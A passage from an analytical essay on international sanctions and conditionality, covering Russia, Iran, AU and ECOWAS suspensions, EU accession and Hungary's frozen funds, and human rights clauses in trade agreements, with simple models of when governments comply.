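Felbermayr and colleagues describe a study by Yalcin and co-authors, who estimate that the costs of trading between Russia and each of China, India and Turkey fell sharply after the invasion, by more than ordinary trade diversion would explain. Yalcin and co-authors think these gains may more than make up for Russia's lost trade with the countries imposing sanctions. That seems too strong as a verdict on the sanctions as a whole, because it leaves out costs outside trade, such as Russia's frozen reserves,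 but it does suggest that early estimates of the damage were too high.

Senders try to close these routes with secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in third countries for dealing with the target. The United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for handling payments for countries under American sanctions. Kwon and co-authors, cited by Felbermayr and colleagues, found that secondary sanctions reduce trade between targets and third countries on average. In Cuba's case, they did more damage than the direct loss of trade with the United States. They work best on companies that need the sender's market or currency more than they need the target's business, so a small refinery or shipping company with no Western customers is hard to pressure.

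The European Union was still sanctioning such companies in November 2026, when it listed oil buyers in China, the United Arab Emirates, the Seychelles and Oman (Powers, 2026, *EU clamps down on Wildberries owner, 50 banks, oil, and shadow fleet*). By December, Ukraine's allies had sanctioned about 600 ships in the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry Russian oil (UA.News, 2026, *UE zaostrzy sankcje wobec szarej floty Rosji*). Ukraine's foreign minister said that tankers already under sanctions still carried 58% of Russia's oil in October. He put Russia's oil earnings for the first ten months of the year at $162 billion (UA.News, 2026, *Przychody Rosji z ropy naftowej za 10 miesięcy mogłyby sfinansować 65 tysięcy*). Ukraine wants tougher enforcement, so his figures need independent confirmation. France's foreign minister admitted that the economic effect of the sanctions and tanker interceptions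 was hard to assess.

Russia has not withdrawn from Ukraine, even as the EU has added sanctions. In October 2026, the EU approved its largest single expansion of the sanctions list since the invasion, with roughly 1,600 listings (Powers 2026, *EU votes through largest ever Russia sanctions list*). In December, the EU agreed on new visa restrictions, and an Irish minister remarked that the conflict was in its fifth year (Powers 2026, *EU agrees on 8 steps to choke off Schengen visas for Russians*).

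More than half of the October listings concerned ballistic missile production, so the EU is clearly also trying to limit what Russia can do, and it may have had some success there.

The case doesn't show whether a heavier cost would have worked. Perhaps the Russian government values the war so highly that no feasible loss would change its mind, or perhaps trade diversion kept the loss too small to do so. The first explanation seems likelier because sanctions have rarely stopped a war already under way, but a government that believes the second can always argue for another round of sanctions.

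### Sudden or gradual pressure

Iacoviello thinks the sanctions on Russia came too gradually. Western governments began with limited measures after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which gave Russia eight years to build what he calls an "economic fortress" before the much heavier sanctions of 2022. In his view, the early measures made Russia more resistant to the later ones.

A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose a sender adds a loss of 1% of GDP each year for four years, while the target learns to replace a further 15% of its losses every year after the first. With p at 0.8, complying saves the target 0.8%, 1.36%, 1.68% and 1.76% of GDP in successive years, always less than the 2% at stake. If the sender had imposed the full 4% at the start, complying would have saved 3.2% in the first year.

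Targets do adapt in this way. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised production in some branches of Iranian farming by up to 30%.

The historical evidence is thinner. Iacoviello argues from a few cases and doesn't test the claim statistically. The League's sanctions on Italy were weak as well as gradual, so we can't tell from that case which fault mattered more. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine after the sudden, severe sanctions of 2022, although by then it had prepared for them. Iran is partial evidence against the claim, because its sanctions were tightened gradually and it still signed a nuclear deal in 2015. The Security Council had tightened its sanctions in four rounds between 2006 and 2010, and the United States and Europe then added much harsher ones.

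Demena and van Bergeijk conclude from their results that sanctions should be swift and unexpected, but they measured how long sanctions lasted, not how suddenly they began. Some sanctions may also have been short because they succeeded, since sanctions normally end when the target gives in. The effect is also tiny. If duration is measured in years, the odds of success fall by only about 1% each year.

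A sender that relies on complete surprise gives up the threat stage, when many targets concede. It can get most of the advantages of both surprise and a threat by announcing a heavy penalty in advance and imposing all of it promptly after a breach. The target can still use the warning to prepare, so this works best where substitutes take years to develop.

### Iran and the value of relief

Iran has twice suffered heavy losses from sanctions and responded in opposite ways. *The Effectiveness of Sanctions as a Tool of Coercive Diplomacy* (Fiedler, 2025) gives figures for both periods, which come from many sources and are best read as rough estimates.

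Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1 million in 2013, and its economy shrank by 12.4% during 2012 and 2013. At first the nuclear programme kept growing, from 3,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in 2006 to 19,000 in 2013. Under the 2015 deal, Iran cut that number to 5,060, limited enrichment to a purity of 3.67% and accepted close inspection. These limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make the material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

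Cost was not all that had changed by then. The Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but the deal let it continue at a low level, so Iran had to give up less. The deal also promised relief from sanctions, and some of it came quickly. Oil exports rose 25% within a year, and the economy grew 13.4% in 2016. Other benefits never arrived, because European banks feared American penalties and stayed away.

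When the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, Iran again suffered a heavy loss, as its economy shrank by about 10% during 2018 and 2019. This time Iran complied less. It exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile in 2019, returned to 20% enrichment in 2021 and later reached 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By May 2025 it had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level.

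Doubt about relief is a plausible reason for the difference. Suppose sanctions would cost a country 10% of GDP after substitution, and complying means giving up something worth 4%. If the country expects a 90% chance of sanctions when it defies the sender and a 20% chance when it complies, complying saves it an expected 7% of GDP, so it complies. Now suppose the sender has withdrawn from an earlier agreement, and the country therefore puts the chance of sanctions after complying at 60%. Complying now saves only 3%, so the country defies. To make complying worthwhile again, the sender would have to raise the loss from sanctions above 13.3% of GDP.

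Iran seemed to take this risk seriously. In talks with the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022, it asked for legally binding guarantees that the United States would not leave again. The talks failed, partly over that demand. But American demands had also changed under the Trump administration, which wanted concessions on Iran's regional policy as well as a stricter nuclear deal, so the stakes were probably higher too.

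The 2015 deal included a procedure called snapback, which was meant to make punishment for a breach credible. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

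Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran, but it couldn't make Russia and China, Iran's most important partners, apply them. Both countries say that the return of the sanctions was unlawful. In September 2026 they vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, though the sanctions remain in force (The Times of Israel, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). In the same month, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

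It also made relief harder to promise. An American president can waive American sanctions, but only a divided Security Council can lift the United Nations sanctions. This problem came up in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end a war that had begun with American and Israeli strikes in February. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026) reports doubts about whether anyone could deliver the economic relief Iran wanted.

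The two governments also disagreed about who should move first. An American official said Iran would get no relief until inspectors had verified its compliance (IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026)). After the first talks, the United States waived its oil sanctions, but only for 60 days (Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026)). Few banks or oil companies would make long-term plans based on such a short waiver.

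Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement. In November he asked what the point was of a deal that might be broken within two months (NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*). Iran now wants the United States to end its naval blockade and sanctions and release frozen assets as conditions of a plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and start nuclear talks (TRT Haber's *İran'dan "ABD savaş ve yaptırımlarla sonuç alamaz" mesajı*). Each side is asking the other to take the risk of complying first.

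The events of 2026 are weaker evidence about sanctions than the earlier periods, because Iran was also under attack and its main demand was a guarantee against another war. Araghchi also has a bargaining reason to sound immovable. In October he said that Iran's policies would stay the same with or without a war (Naharnet's *Iran says resumption of war would not change its stances* (2026)). The period from 2018 to 2020 is a better test. Iran suffered a loss about as large as the one before the 2015 deal but had much less reason to believe that a concession would end it, and it expanded its nuclear programme.

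## Does suspending a state from an international organisation bring it back into line?

Few international organisations could inflict losses like those Iran suffered. Most can do little more than suspend a member that breaks its commitments, and suspension alone seldom seems to change how a government rules. Suspended states often return, but in several of the best-known cases the organisation had accepted less than it first demanded, or the offending ruler had lost power for other reasons.

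### What a suspended member loses

Membership gives a state recognition, a claim on the organisation's resources and a chance to influence other states' policies (Klabbers 2022, *Inclusion and Exclusion in International Organizations*). A suspended state usually loses its vote and its seat at meetings. The African Union and the organisation of French-speaking countries can also refuse to employ the state's nationals and end their programmes there, according to fieldwork at both organisations (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*). Trade normally continues unless the organisation adds economic sanctions.

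The member's duties continue too. The AU still expects a suspended state to pay its dues and carry out AU decisions (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2014, *The Punishment Phase*). Expulsion and voluntary exit end both duties and rights. According to Good Authority, a political science website, no organisation is known to have refused to let a member leave, even where its treaty did not mention leaving. A suspended government can therefore nearly always leave, and some governments leave before the vote to suspend them. Greece's military rulers left the Council of Europe in 1969, when it was about to suspend them. Greece rejoined in 1974, after they had fallen.

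### What the counts show

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have also compiled the main collection of exits, which covers 534 organisations since 1914. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) reports 488 exits up to 2022, of which 387 are withdrawals. The other 100 or so are suspensions, and more than half of these followed what they call democratic backsliding, which includes coups, rigged elections and human rights abuses.

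About half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organisation. For withdrawals and suspensions together, Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) reports only that most states return. Neither finding measures compliance, because an organisation can readmit a state that has not reformed. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 for its violence against protesters and readmitted it in 2023, although it had the same president and had not reformed.

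Their 2024 study is a better test, since it looks at what happened inside suspended countries. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no improvement in the level of democracy, the time until the next election or the intensity of civil war while a suspension lasted, and human rights were worse. The study compared suspended countries with others, few of which had just had a coup, so it can't rule out that things would have been even worse without the suspension. It also leaves out smaller steps, such as publishing a timetable for elections, for which no worldwide data exist. But if suspension regularly restored democratic government, some sign of it should have appeared in the results.

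The study does find harm to reputation. In the year of a suspension, a country's score on a 100-point political risk index that investors use was 2.7 points worse than expected. The effect was clearest for poorer countries and for governments between democracy and dictatorship. The coup itself probably explains some of the effect, because the index includes government stability and the army's role in politics. The researchers control for backsliding, but with a yes-or-no measure that treats a coup and a small drop in a human rights score alike.

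Governments' loud protests against suspension show that it does them some harm, but protesting takes little effort, and the harm may still be far too small to make a ruler give up power.

### Coups, elections and readmission

Organisations ignore most backsliding. Between 1980 and 2007, some 55 to 105 cases occurred each year, and about two a year led to a suspension, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found. Their definition is broad enough to include states of emergency and modest declines in human rights, so many of these were cases in which nobody would have expected a suspension. Coups are different. By late 2023 the AU had suspended every country that had a coup since 2003 except Chad, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*

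The AU demands more than a return to elections, because its charter on democracy also bars coup leaders from standing in the vote meant to restore constitutional order (Amani Africa's *Coup d'état continues to surge*). The AU suspended Gabon after General Brice Oligui Nguema took power in August 2023. He won the presidential election of April 2025, and the AU readmitted the country within weeks. Mamady Doumbouya, who led Guinea's 2021 coup, won an election in December 2025 and took office on 17 January 2026. The AU congratulated him and lifted Guinea's suspension five days later (IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*).

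The Commonwealth, which consists mostly of former British territories, has a similar record:

| Country | Organisation | Suspended | Readmitted | Who governed at readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Commonwealth | 1995 | 1999 | An elected civilian |
| Pakistan | Commonwealth | 1999 | 2004 | The coup leader |
| Fiji | Commonwealth | 2006 | 2014 | The coup leader, after winning an election |
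| Madagascar | African Union | 2009 | 2014 | A new elected president |
| Guinea | African Union | 2021 | 2026 | The coup leader, after winning an election |
| Gabon | African Union | 2023 | 2025 | The coup leader, after winning an election |

These six cases are well known and not a random sample, but in four of them the man who had seized power still held it when the suspension ended. Nigeria returned to civilian rule only after its dictator, Sani Abacha, died in 1998. The Commonwealth readmitted Pakistan but suspended it again three years later, after its ruler declared a state of emergency.

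Madagascar is the best evidence that outside pressure can matter. The army helped Andry Rajoelina into power in 2009. The AU and neighbouring states insisted that he should not run for president, and an electoral court removed him from the ballot in 2013. An ally of his won that election. Rajoelina became president after the next one, and another coup overthrew him in October 2025.

It is hard to say how much suspension contributed to the elections in Gabon and Guinea, because a ruler who controls the state and expects to win has his own reasons to hold a vote. In the compliance condition, G + R was small because neither man had to give up anything he valued much. They would have had to give up far more if the AU had enforced its ban on coup leaders.

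### Russia and the Council of Europe

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. This was narrower than suspension from the whole organisation, because Russia kept its seat on the Committee of Ministers, where governments meet, and its citizens could still take it to the European Court of Human Rights.

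The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe suspended Russia's voting rights to press it to reverse the annexation of Crimea. Russia responded by boycotting the Assembly, and in 2017 it stopped paying its dues, which were roughly 7% of the Council's budget. The Assembly restored the delegation's rights in June 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. By then the penalty was costing the Council money, and the Russian government valued its votes in the Assembly far less than Crimea.

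Another consideration, besides money, was that Russians would have lost access to the court if Russia had left. Steininger (2021), a legal scholar, finds that human rights bodies in Europe, Africa and the Americas have been reluctant to suspend or expel members because they fear the effect on the population and on civil society. Even so, the 2019 decision taught Russia that it could wait out a suspension. A target that has learned this will expect *a*, the chance that exclusion stays in place if it defies the sender, to be low.

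The Council of Europe suspended Russia the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member, in February 2022. Russia announced its withdrawal on 15 March, and the Council expelled it the next day. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think Russia made the announcement to save face. They also point out that leaving suited the government, because Russians had brought more cases to the European Court of Human Rights than any other nationality. By expelling Russia, the Council gave up the court's jurisdiction over new Russian abuses.

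Russia treated other organisations differently from the Council of Europe. In May 2022 its foreign ministry drew up a list of bodies it might leave, including the WTO and the World Health Organization, but then said little more about them. By leaving the WTO, Russia would have lost its say on trade rules and access to a dispute procedure it was using, whereas membership of the Council of Europe had mostly brought the government adverse judgments.

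### The Sahel states leave ECOWAS

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) put much more pressure on its members than the AU did. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in July 2023. ECOWAS suspended Mali and Burkina Faso. It did not suspend Niger until December, because it still regarded the ousted president as head of state, but before then it closed its members' borders with Niger, froze Nigerien assets and threatened to invade. The AU's security council did not support military action, and the two organisations gave the coup leaders different ultimatums, according to the Institute for Security Studies.

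In January 2024 the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they would leave ECOWAS. Within a month ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, while the ousted president was still a prisoner. The three countries left in January 2025 and now have their own organisation, the Alliance of Sahel States. During 2025 the military rulers of Mali and Niger each took a new five-year term without an election.

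Suspension alone probably didn't make Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger leave ECOWAS. The African Union had also suspended all three, without closing borders or threatening war, and they remained members of it when they left ECOWAS. That suggests the sanctions and the threat to invade mattered more. But in March 2025 they also left the organisation of French-speaking countries, which had suspended them without economic sanctions. All three governments had broken with France by then, so they had less use for that membership.

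Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers than other organisations. This is an average over all members, most of which never have those powers used against them, so it is weak evidence of what a government does after being punished.

### How exit limits the penalty

Suppose full membership gives a government benefits worth 10 and burdens worth 4, in dues and unwelcome duties, for a net gain of 6. If suspension removes 7 of the benefits and none of the burdens, the government has a net loss of 1 and would do better to leave. It will stay only if it expects to regain its rights on terms it can accept.

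The AU readmitted Gabon without Nguema giving up the presidency. ECOWAS, however, initially wanted Niger's new rulers to hand power back to the man they had overthrown. No benefit of membership was likely to outweigh losing power, and by leaving they escaped both the dues and the demands.

Because a member can leave, its loss L can't exceed what membership is worth to it, unless other states add penalties that continue after it has gone. This limit is high for a country that depends on the organisation's market or money and low for one that mostly gets meetings and criticism. In an extreme case, the Organization of American States suspended Cuba in 1962 and lifted the suspension in 2009, but Cuba said it had no interest in returning.

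Countries that withdraw from international organisations are less likely to win a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council, and other states are less willing to sign treaties with them, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*. But in their chapter on withdrawal, they find limited material losses on average, even from leaving economic organisations. They think this is partly because states tend to leave when they have little to lose. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a country that left an organisation it depended on.

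### Suspending to protect the rule

An organisation may have good reason to suspend a government even if it doesn't expect that government to change. A government that breaks the rules but keeps its vote can help decide how the other members respond. In 2004 the Caribbean Community refused to recognise Haiti's unelected interim prime minister before he could vote to take the country out of the organisation. Members that do nothing also suggest that the rule won't always be enforced. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, argues that the AU made its punishments less of a deterrent by not suspending Chad after the military takeover of 2021.

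Deterrence is hard to observe because a coup that never happens leaves no record. The available evidence is not encouraging. The Institute for Security Studies credits AU sanctions against coups with "evident success" between 1960 and 2019, but the AU did not exist until 2002, so it can't have been responsible for most of that period. The institute's *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* reports that the AU then suspended members seven times between June 2019 and August 2023.

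A first suspension has not reliably prevented a second. *When States Misbehave* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists AU suspensions of Mauritania in both 2005 and 2008. The AU also suspended Guinea in 2008, Madagascar in 2009 and Niger in 2010, and each of the three has since had another coup and another suspension, most recently Madagascar in October 2025 (DW, *Can African Union prevent military coups like in Madagascar?*, 2025).

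These countries are unstable and might have had more coups without the AU's rule. Testing that would require comparing similar countries inside and outside the rule, before and after it began. Even so, suspension has been close to certain for two decades, so the recent coups suggest that many officers don't regard it as much of a loss.

Amani Africa, which follows the AU's work, thinks the AU has itself made coups worthwhile again by recognising their leaders as legitimate rulers, which is what those leaders most want. Given Gabon's example, an officer planning a coup can expect the AU to suspend his country for about 20 months and then recognise him as its ruler. The AU could make coups less attractive by keeping a country suspended for as long as its coup leader governs. A ruler would then have to choose between his office and full membership, and some would take their countries out of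 the AU, as the rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger did with ECOWAS.

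## Do states comply to gain membership or trade preferences, and keep complying afterwards?

A government that wants to join an organisation cannot escape its pressure by leaving, as a military ruler can when an organisation punishes his country. The European Union (EU) has used this advantage more than any other body. Twelve countries joined it in 2004 and 2007, ten of them former communist states that had rewritten much of their law to qualify. The prospect of membership seems to change governments' conduct more than suspension does, at least while they are waiting to join. After a country joins, its compliance depends largely on what the EU can still take away and on who governs.

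### Why applicants comply

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, explained these reforms with what they call the external incentives model. A government adopts a rule when it expects the reward to be worth more than the political cost of the change. They put the model in words, but a formula close to the compliance condition captures most of it:

(q₁ − q₀) × W × δᵀ > C

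W is the value of the reward to the government, and C is the domestic cost of adopting the rule. The government's chance of getting the reward is q₁ if it adopts the rule and q₀ if it doesn't. T is the number of years until the reward arrives, and δ is the share of its value that remains after each year of waiting. Suppose the reward is membership, with W = 10, C = 4 and δ = 0.9.

| Years to wait | Chance of reward if it adopts the rule | Chance if it doesn't | Expected gain from adopting | Response |
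|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 4.7 | Adopts |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 2.8 | Refuses |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 2.4 | Refuses |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 2.4 | Refuses |

The government will not carry out the reform if it doubts either the EU's promise to admit the country (third row) or its threat to keep the country out (fourth row).

*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017) explains why the EU finds it hard to make its promise of membership and its threat of exclusion believable at the same time. The Western Balkan countries do almost 75% of their trade with the EU but supply only about 1% of its imports. Because the EU can easily do without them, they believe the threat but may doubt that it will ever let them in. As negotiations advance and the EU invests more in them, the promise becomes more believable and the threat less so.

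The formula leaves out how clear the conditions are. Governments that don't know exactly what the EU requires tend to delay or take the wrong measures. The cost C also varies a lot between rules. Independent courts and a free press may threaten a government's hold on power, while a product standard rarely does. Some governments welcome an outside demand because it helps them push a reform past their opponents.

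Applicants have accepted painful demands when a reward was close. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of membership negotiations depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina. Serbia began talks with Kosovo, whose independence it rejects, when the EU made clear in 2011 that it would otherwise block Serbia's membership bid.

Turkey reformed after the EU made it an official candidate in 1999 and went backwards after 2005, when it became clear that many Europeans would oppose its entry whatever it did. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat this as the clearest case of the EU's membership offer losing credibility. But Turkey's ruling party had at first wanted to weaken the old state establishment for its own reasons, and once it controlled the state, further limits on government power would have constrained the party itself. Because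 the credibility of the offer and the party's own interest in reform both changed, Turkey is a poor test of the effect of either.

Macedonia reformed more when EU membership seemed within reach. It reformed eagerly until Greece, which objected to the country's name, blocked the start of membership negotiations from 2009. Reform then slowed, but picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a settlement of the dispute seemed possible. The same prime minister was in office throughout, so a change of government can't explain the revival. The country changed its name to North Macedonia in 2019, but France and then Bulgaria held up the talks. Other applicants could reasonably conclude that a major concession might bring them nothing.

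### How much the offer of membership added

The main statistical test of these ideas is Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (2008). They studied 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004 and found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered a credible prospect of membership. They measured democracy by the political rights scores of Freedom House, an American organisation, rescaled to run from 0 (none) to 6 (full). They compared each score with what the EU had been offering four years earlier, because reforms often have to wait for an election. They controlled for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the number of democratic neighbours.

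*EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, an earlier draft by Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007), estimates the size of the effect from 388 observations. In a simple regression, countries with a credible offer of membership scored 3.2 points higher than countries to which the EU offered nothing. Part of that gap reflects lasting differences between countries such as Poland and Syria. Looking only at changes within each country over time reduces the effect to 1.2 points. This estimate is more believable, and it is still a fifth of the whole scale.

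Credibility seems to matter less in these results than the model suggests. A less credible offer of membership raised the score by 1.1 points within countries, nearly as much as a credible one (1.2 points). Credibility made more difference for association agreements, which give a country trade access and aid. These raised the score by 0.6 points when the EU attached credible conditions and had no clear effect when it didn't. Perhaps even a doubtful chance of membership was worth a lot in the 1990s, or perhaps the two grades of credibility were too coarse to show the difference.

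The EU also tended to offer membership to countries that were already becoming democratic, and governments that intended to reform had more reason to ask for it. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz got similar results when they left out countries that Freedom House already rated as free, but this excludes only established democracies, not countries that were still becoming democratic. Changes that would have happened anyway probably account for some of the 1.2 points.

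Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2016), in *Coming Together or Drifting Apart?*, also found that offering membership had a robust effect, but that conditions without the offer had no systematic effect. The EU did more to make government effective than to make it democratic, as one would expect if rulers are less willing to give up power than to improve their administration.

### After they joined

New EU members kept complying with most EU law after they joined, although Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance to slip once applicants had gained the reward of membership. Between 2008 and 2015, the European Commission, the EU's executive, generally sent new members fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than it sent old ones, with Poland the main exception. Studies of how countries apply the rules in practice also found the new members no worse overall, so their good record doesn't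 come only from passing the required laws.

The EU can still punish breaches of these rules after a country joins, because the Commission can take members to court and the court can fine them. But old members face the same fines, so fines alone can't explain why the newcomers complied better. Part of the explanation may be that some newcomers acquired offices and trained officials while preparing to join, and those countries later complied better. This fits the managerial school's view that compliance depends on capacity as well as penalties.

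The new members' record on democracy was worse. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened the courts. The EU's treaty allows it to suspend a member's voting rights for this, but all the other members must first agree that a breach exists, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other. The EU had more success where a government's actions also broke ordinary EU law. Hungary, for example, gave way over a rule that forced judges to retire early, but it compensated many of them instead of giving them their jobs back, and so kept much of what it had gained from the rule.

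### Hungary's frozen funds

In December 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it withhold budget money from a member, but only for breaches of the rule of law that put that money at risk, such as corrupt contracts or prosecutors who ignore fraud. A weighted majority of governments can approve withholding the money, so Hungary needed far more than one ally to stop it. Other EU rules let the Commission withhold funds over judicial independence and fundamental rights.

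In December 2022 the member governments used the regulation to freeze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which help the EU's poorer regions. The Commission was also blocking the rest of these funds, nearly €22 billion in all, under other rules. A year later Viktor Orbán's government changed how the courts worked, for example by preventing officials from choosing which supreme court judges heard a case. On 13 December 2023 Hungary published a law that the Commission had required, and the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion the same evening, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023).

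The timing caused a dispute because EU leaders were about to meet and needed Orbán's cooperation on aid to Ukraine. The European Parliament sued, arguing that the Commission had released the money for political reasons. The Commission replied that Hungary had met the agreed conditions, so it had to pay (Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*). In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, recommended annulling the release. In her view, the Commission may pay only when the reforms are in force and the country is applying them (Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). Her opinion doesn't bind the court, but it makes the same distinction between passing a law and complying that came up with Congo's and Laos's ivory plans.

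In December 2023, Hungary wanted money from the EU and the EU wanted Hungary not to use its veto, so each had leverage over the other. If the Parliament is right about the Commission's motive, a member with a valuable veto can get some of its money back without fully complying, which raises q₀ for that member and for any other member that notices.

Hungary also lost some money permanently, because funds frozen under the 2020 regulation expire if they stay frozen for more than two years after the year they were budgeted for. It lost €1.04 billion at the end of 2024 and another €1.08 billion at the end of 2025 (Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026)). Hungary therefore faced a deadline each year, but Orbán still didn't make the remaining reforms. By April 2026 the EU was withholding roughly €18 billion, including €10.4 billion from its pandemic recovery fund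 (CEPS's *Orban’s defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026)). That was about 8% of Hungary's annual GDP, though the country would have received it over several years.

### The money and the election

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, who had promised to recover the money. Magyar took office on 9 May, and later that month he and the Commission agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion. Hungary had to meet 27 main conditions and more than 100 smaller ones (Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*). It agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. It also strengthened its anti-corruption authority, changed its rules on public contracts and began to phase out the trusts through which Orbán's allies had controlled universities (Pala 2026, *EU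 unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, and later reports).

By October the government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, and the member governments released €4.2 billion (Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026)). After the two losses, this was all that remained of the €6.3 billion frozen in 2022. In November the Commission found in a preliminary assessment that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for up to €10 billion of recovery money, with only a report on tax rules incomplete (The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*).

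The change of government explains most of the reform, since Orbán refused much the same offer that Magyar accepted. Accepting would have required Orbán to give up control over institutions he had spent 16 years building and to let outside prosecutors examine contracts his own government had awarded. Magyar had no stake in Orbán's system and had won votes by promising to dismantle it. His party's two-thirds majority in parliament also let him change laws that a smaller majority could not have changed.

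The money probably explains much of the speed and detail of the new government's reforms. The deadline for the recovery fund's conditions was the end of August, less than four months after Magyar took office, and the EU had already specified the reforms it wanted. Without that deadline, a new government with an economy to rescue might have left public procurement or the university trusts until later. The money also had an effect under Orbán, though a smaller one. He changed the courts in 2023, when the €10.2 billion was worth more to him than what he gave up by making the reforms.

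The frozen funds may also have helped Magyar win. Hungary's economy had stagnated for years, and Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026) partly attributes his victory to his promise of closer ties with the EU. If that promise decided the election, the freeze worked by influencing voters after it had failed to move Orbán's government. But voters had many other reasons to turn against a government that had been in power for 16 years, and one election can't show how many had the funds in mind. The freeze could also have helped Orbán, who used it to portray the EU as hostile to Hungary.

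The EU is still withholding a further €2 billion or so over asylum, academic freedom and a child protection law that restricts material about gay and transgender people. Magyar's government has promised to settle these matters by the end of 2026. It stands to gain much less politically from changing the asylum and child protection laws than from fighting corruption, so changing them would be better evidence that the money influences its decisions.

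It is too early to know whether the other reforms have changed conduct. The Commission's conditions mostly cover laws, institutions and investments, and corruption in public contracts could continue under better rules. The EU will also have less to withhold once it has paid. But Hungary will still want money from later budgets, and its new membership of the prosecutor's office would give outsiders a way to detect fraud without the government's help.

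### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

Most countries can't join the EU, so the rewards they are offered for complying are usually smaller, such as lower tariffs. In *Trading Human Rights*, Emilie Hafner-Burton (2005) studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002 to see whether trade agreements could reduce repression, meaning abuses such as torture, political imprisonment and killings by the state. She distinguished agreements that only declare support for human rights from those that let members withdraw trade benefits from a government that violates them.

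She found less repression in countries whose agreements had enforceable clauses. Agreements that contained only declarations made no consistent difference, and neither did ordinary human rights treaties. She concluded that governments improved because they had something to lose. Her finding applies the enforcement school's argument to human rights, and seems to show that a fairly small economic penalty can protect people from their own government.

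Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited*, argued that Hafner-Burton had the order of events wrong. A government that expects to torture its opponents has good reason to avoid an agreement that would punish it for doing so, while one that expects to behave well risks little by signing. Countries with enforceable human rights clauses in their trade agreements would therefore have less repression even if nobody ever enforced the clauses. When Spilker and Böhmelt modelled which countries enter such agreements, the estimated effect of the clauses shrank.

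Their result doesn't prove the clauses are useless. Any such correction depends on how well the researchers can predict who signs, and a reforming government may sign partly to bind a worse successor. The benefit would then appear only in the few countries where such a successor came to power and held back from repression, which an average over 177 states could easily miss. But the reply undermines the claim that enforceable clauses regularly turn repressive governments into better ones, and cases in which the EU withdrew trade benefits provide little evidence for it.

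### Cambodia and Sri Lanka lose their preferences

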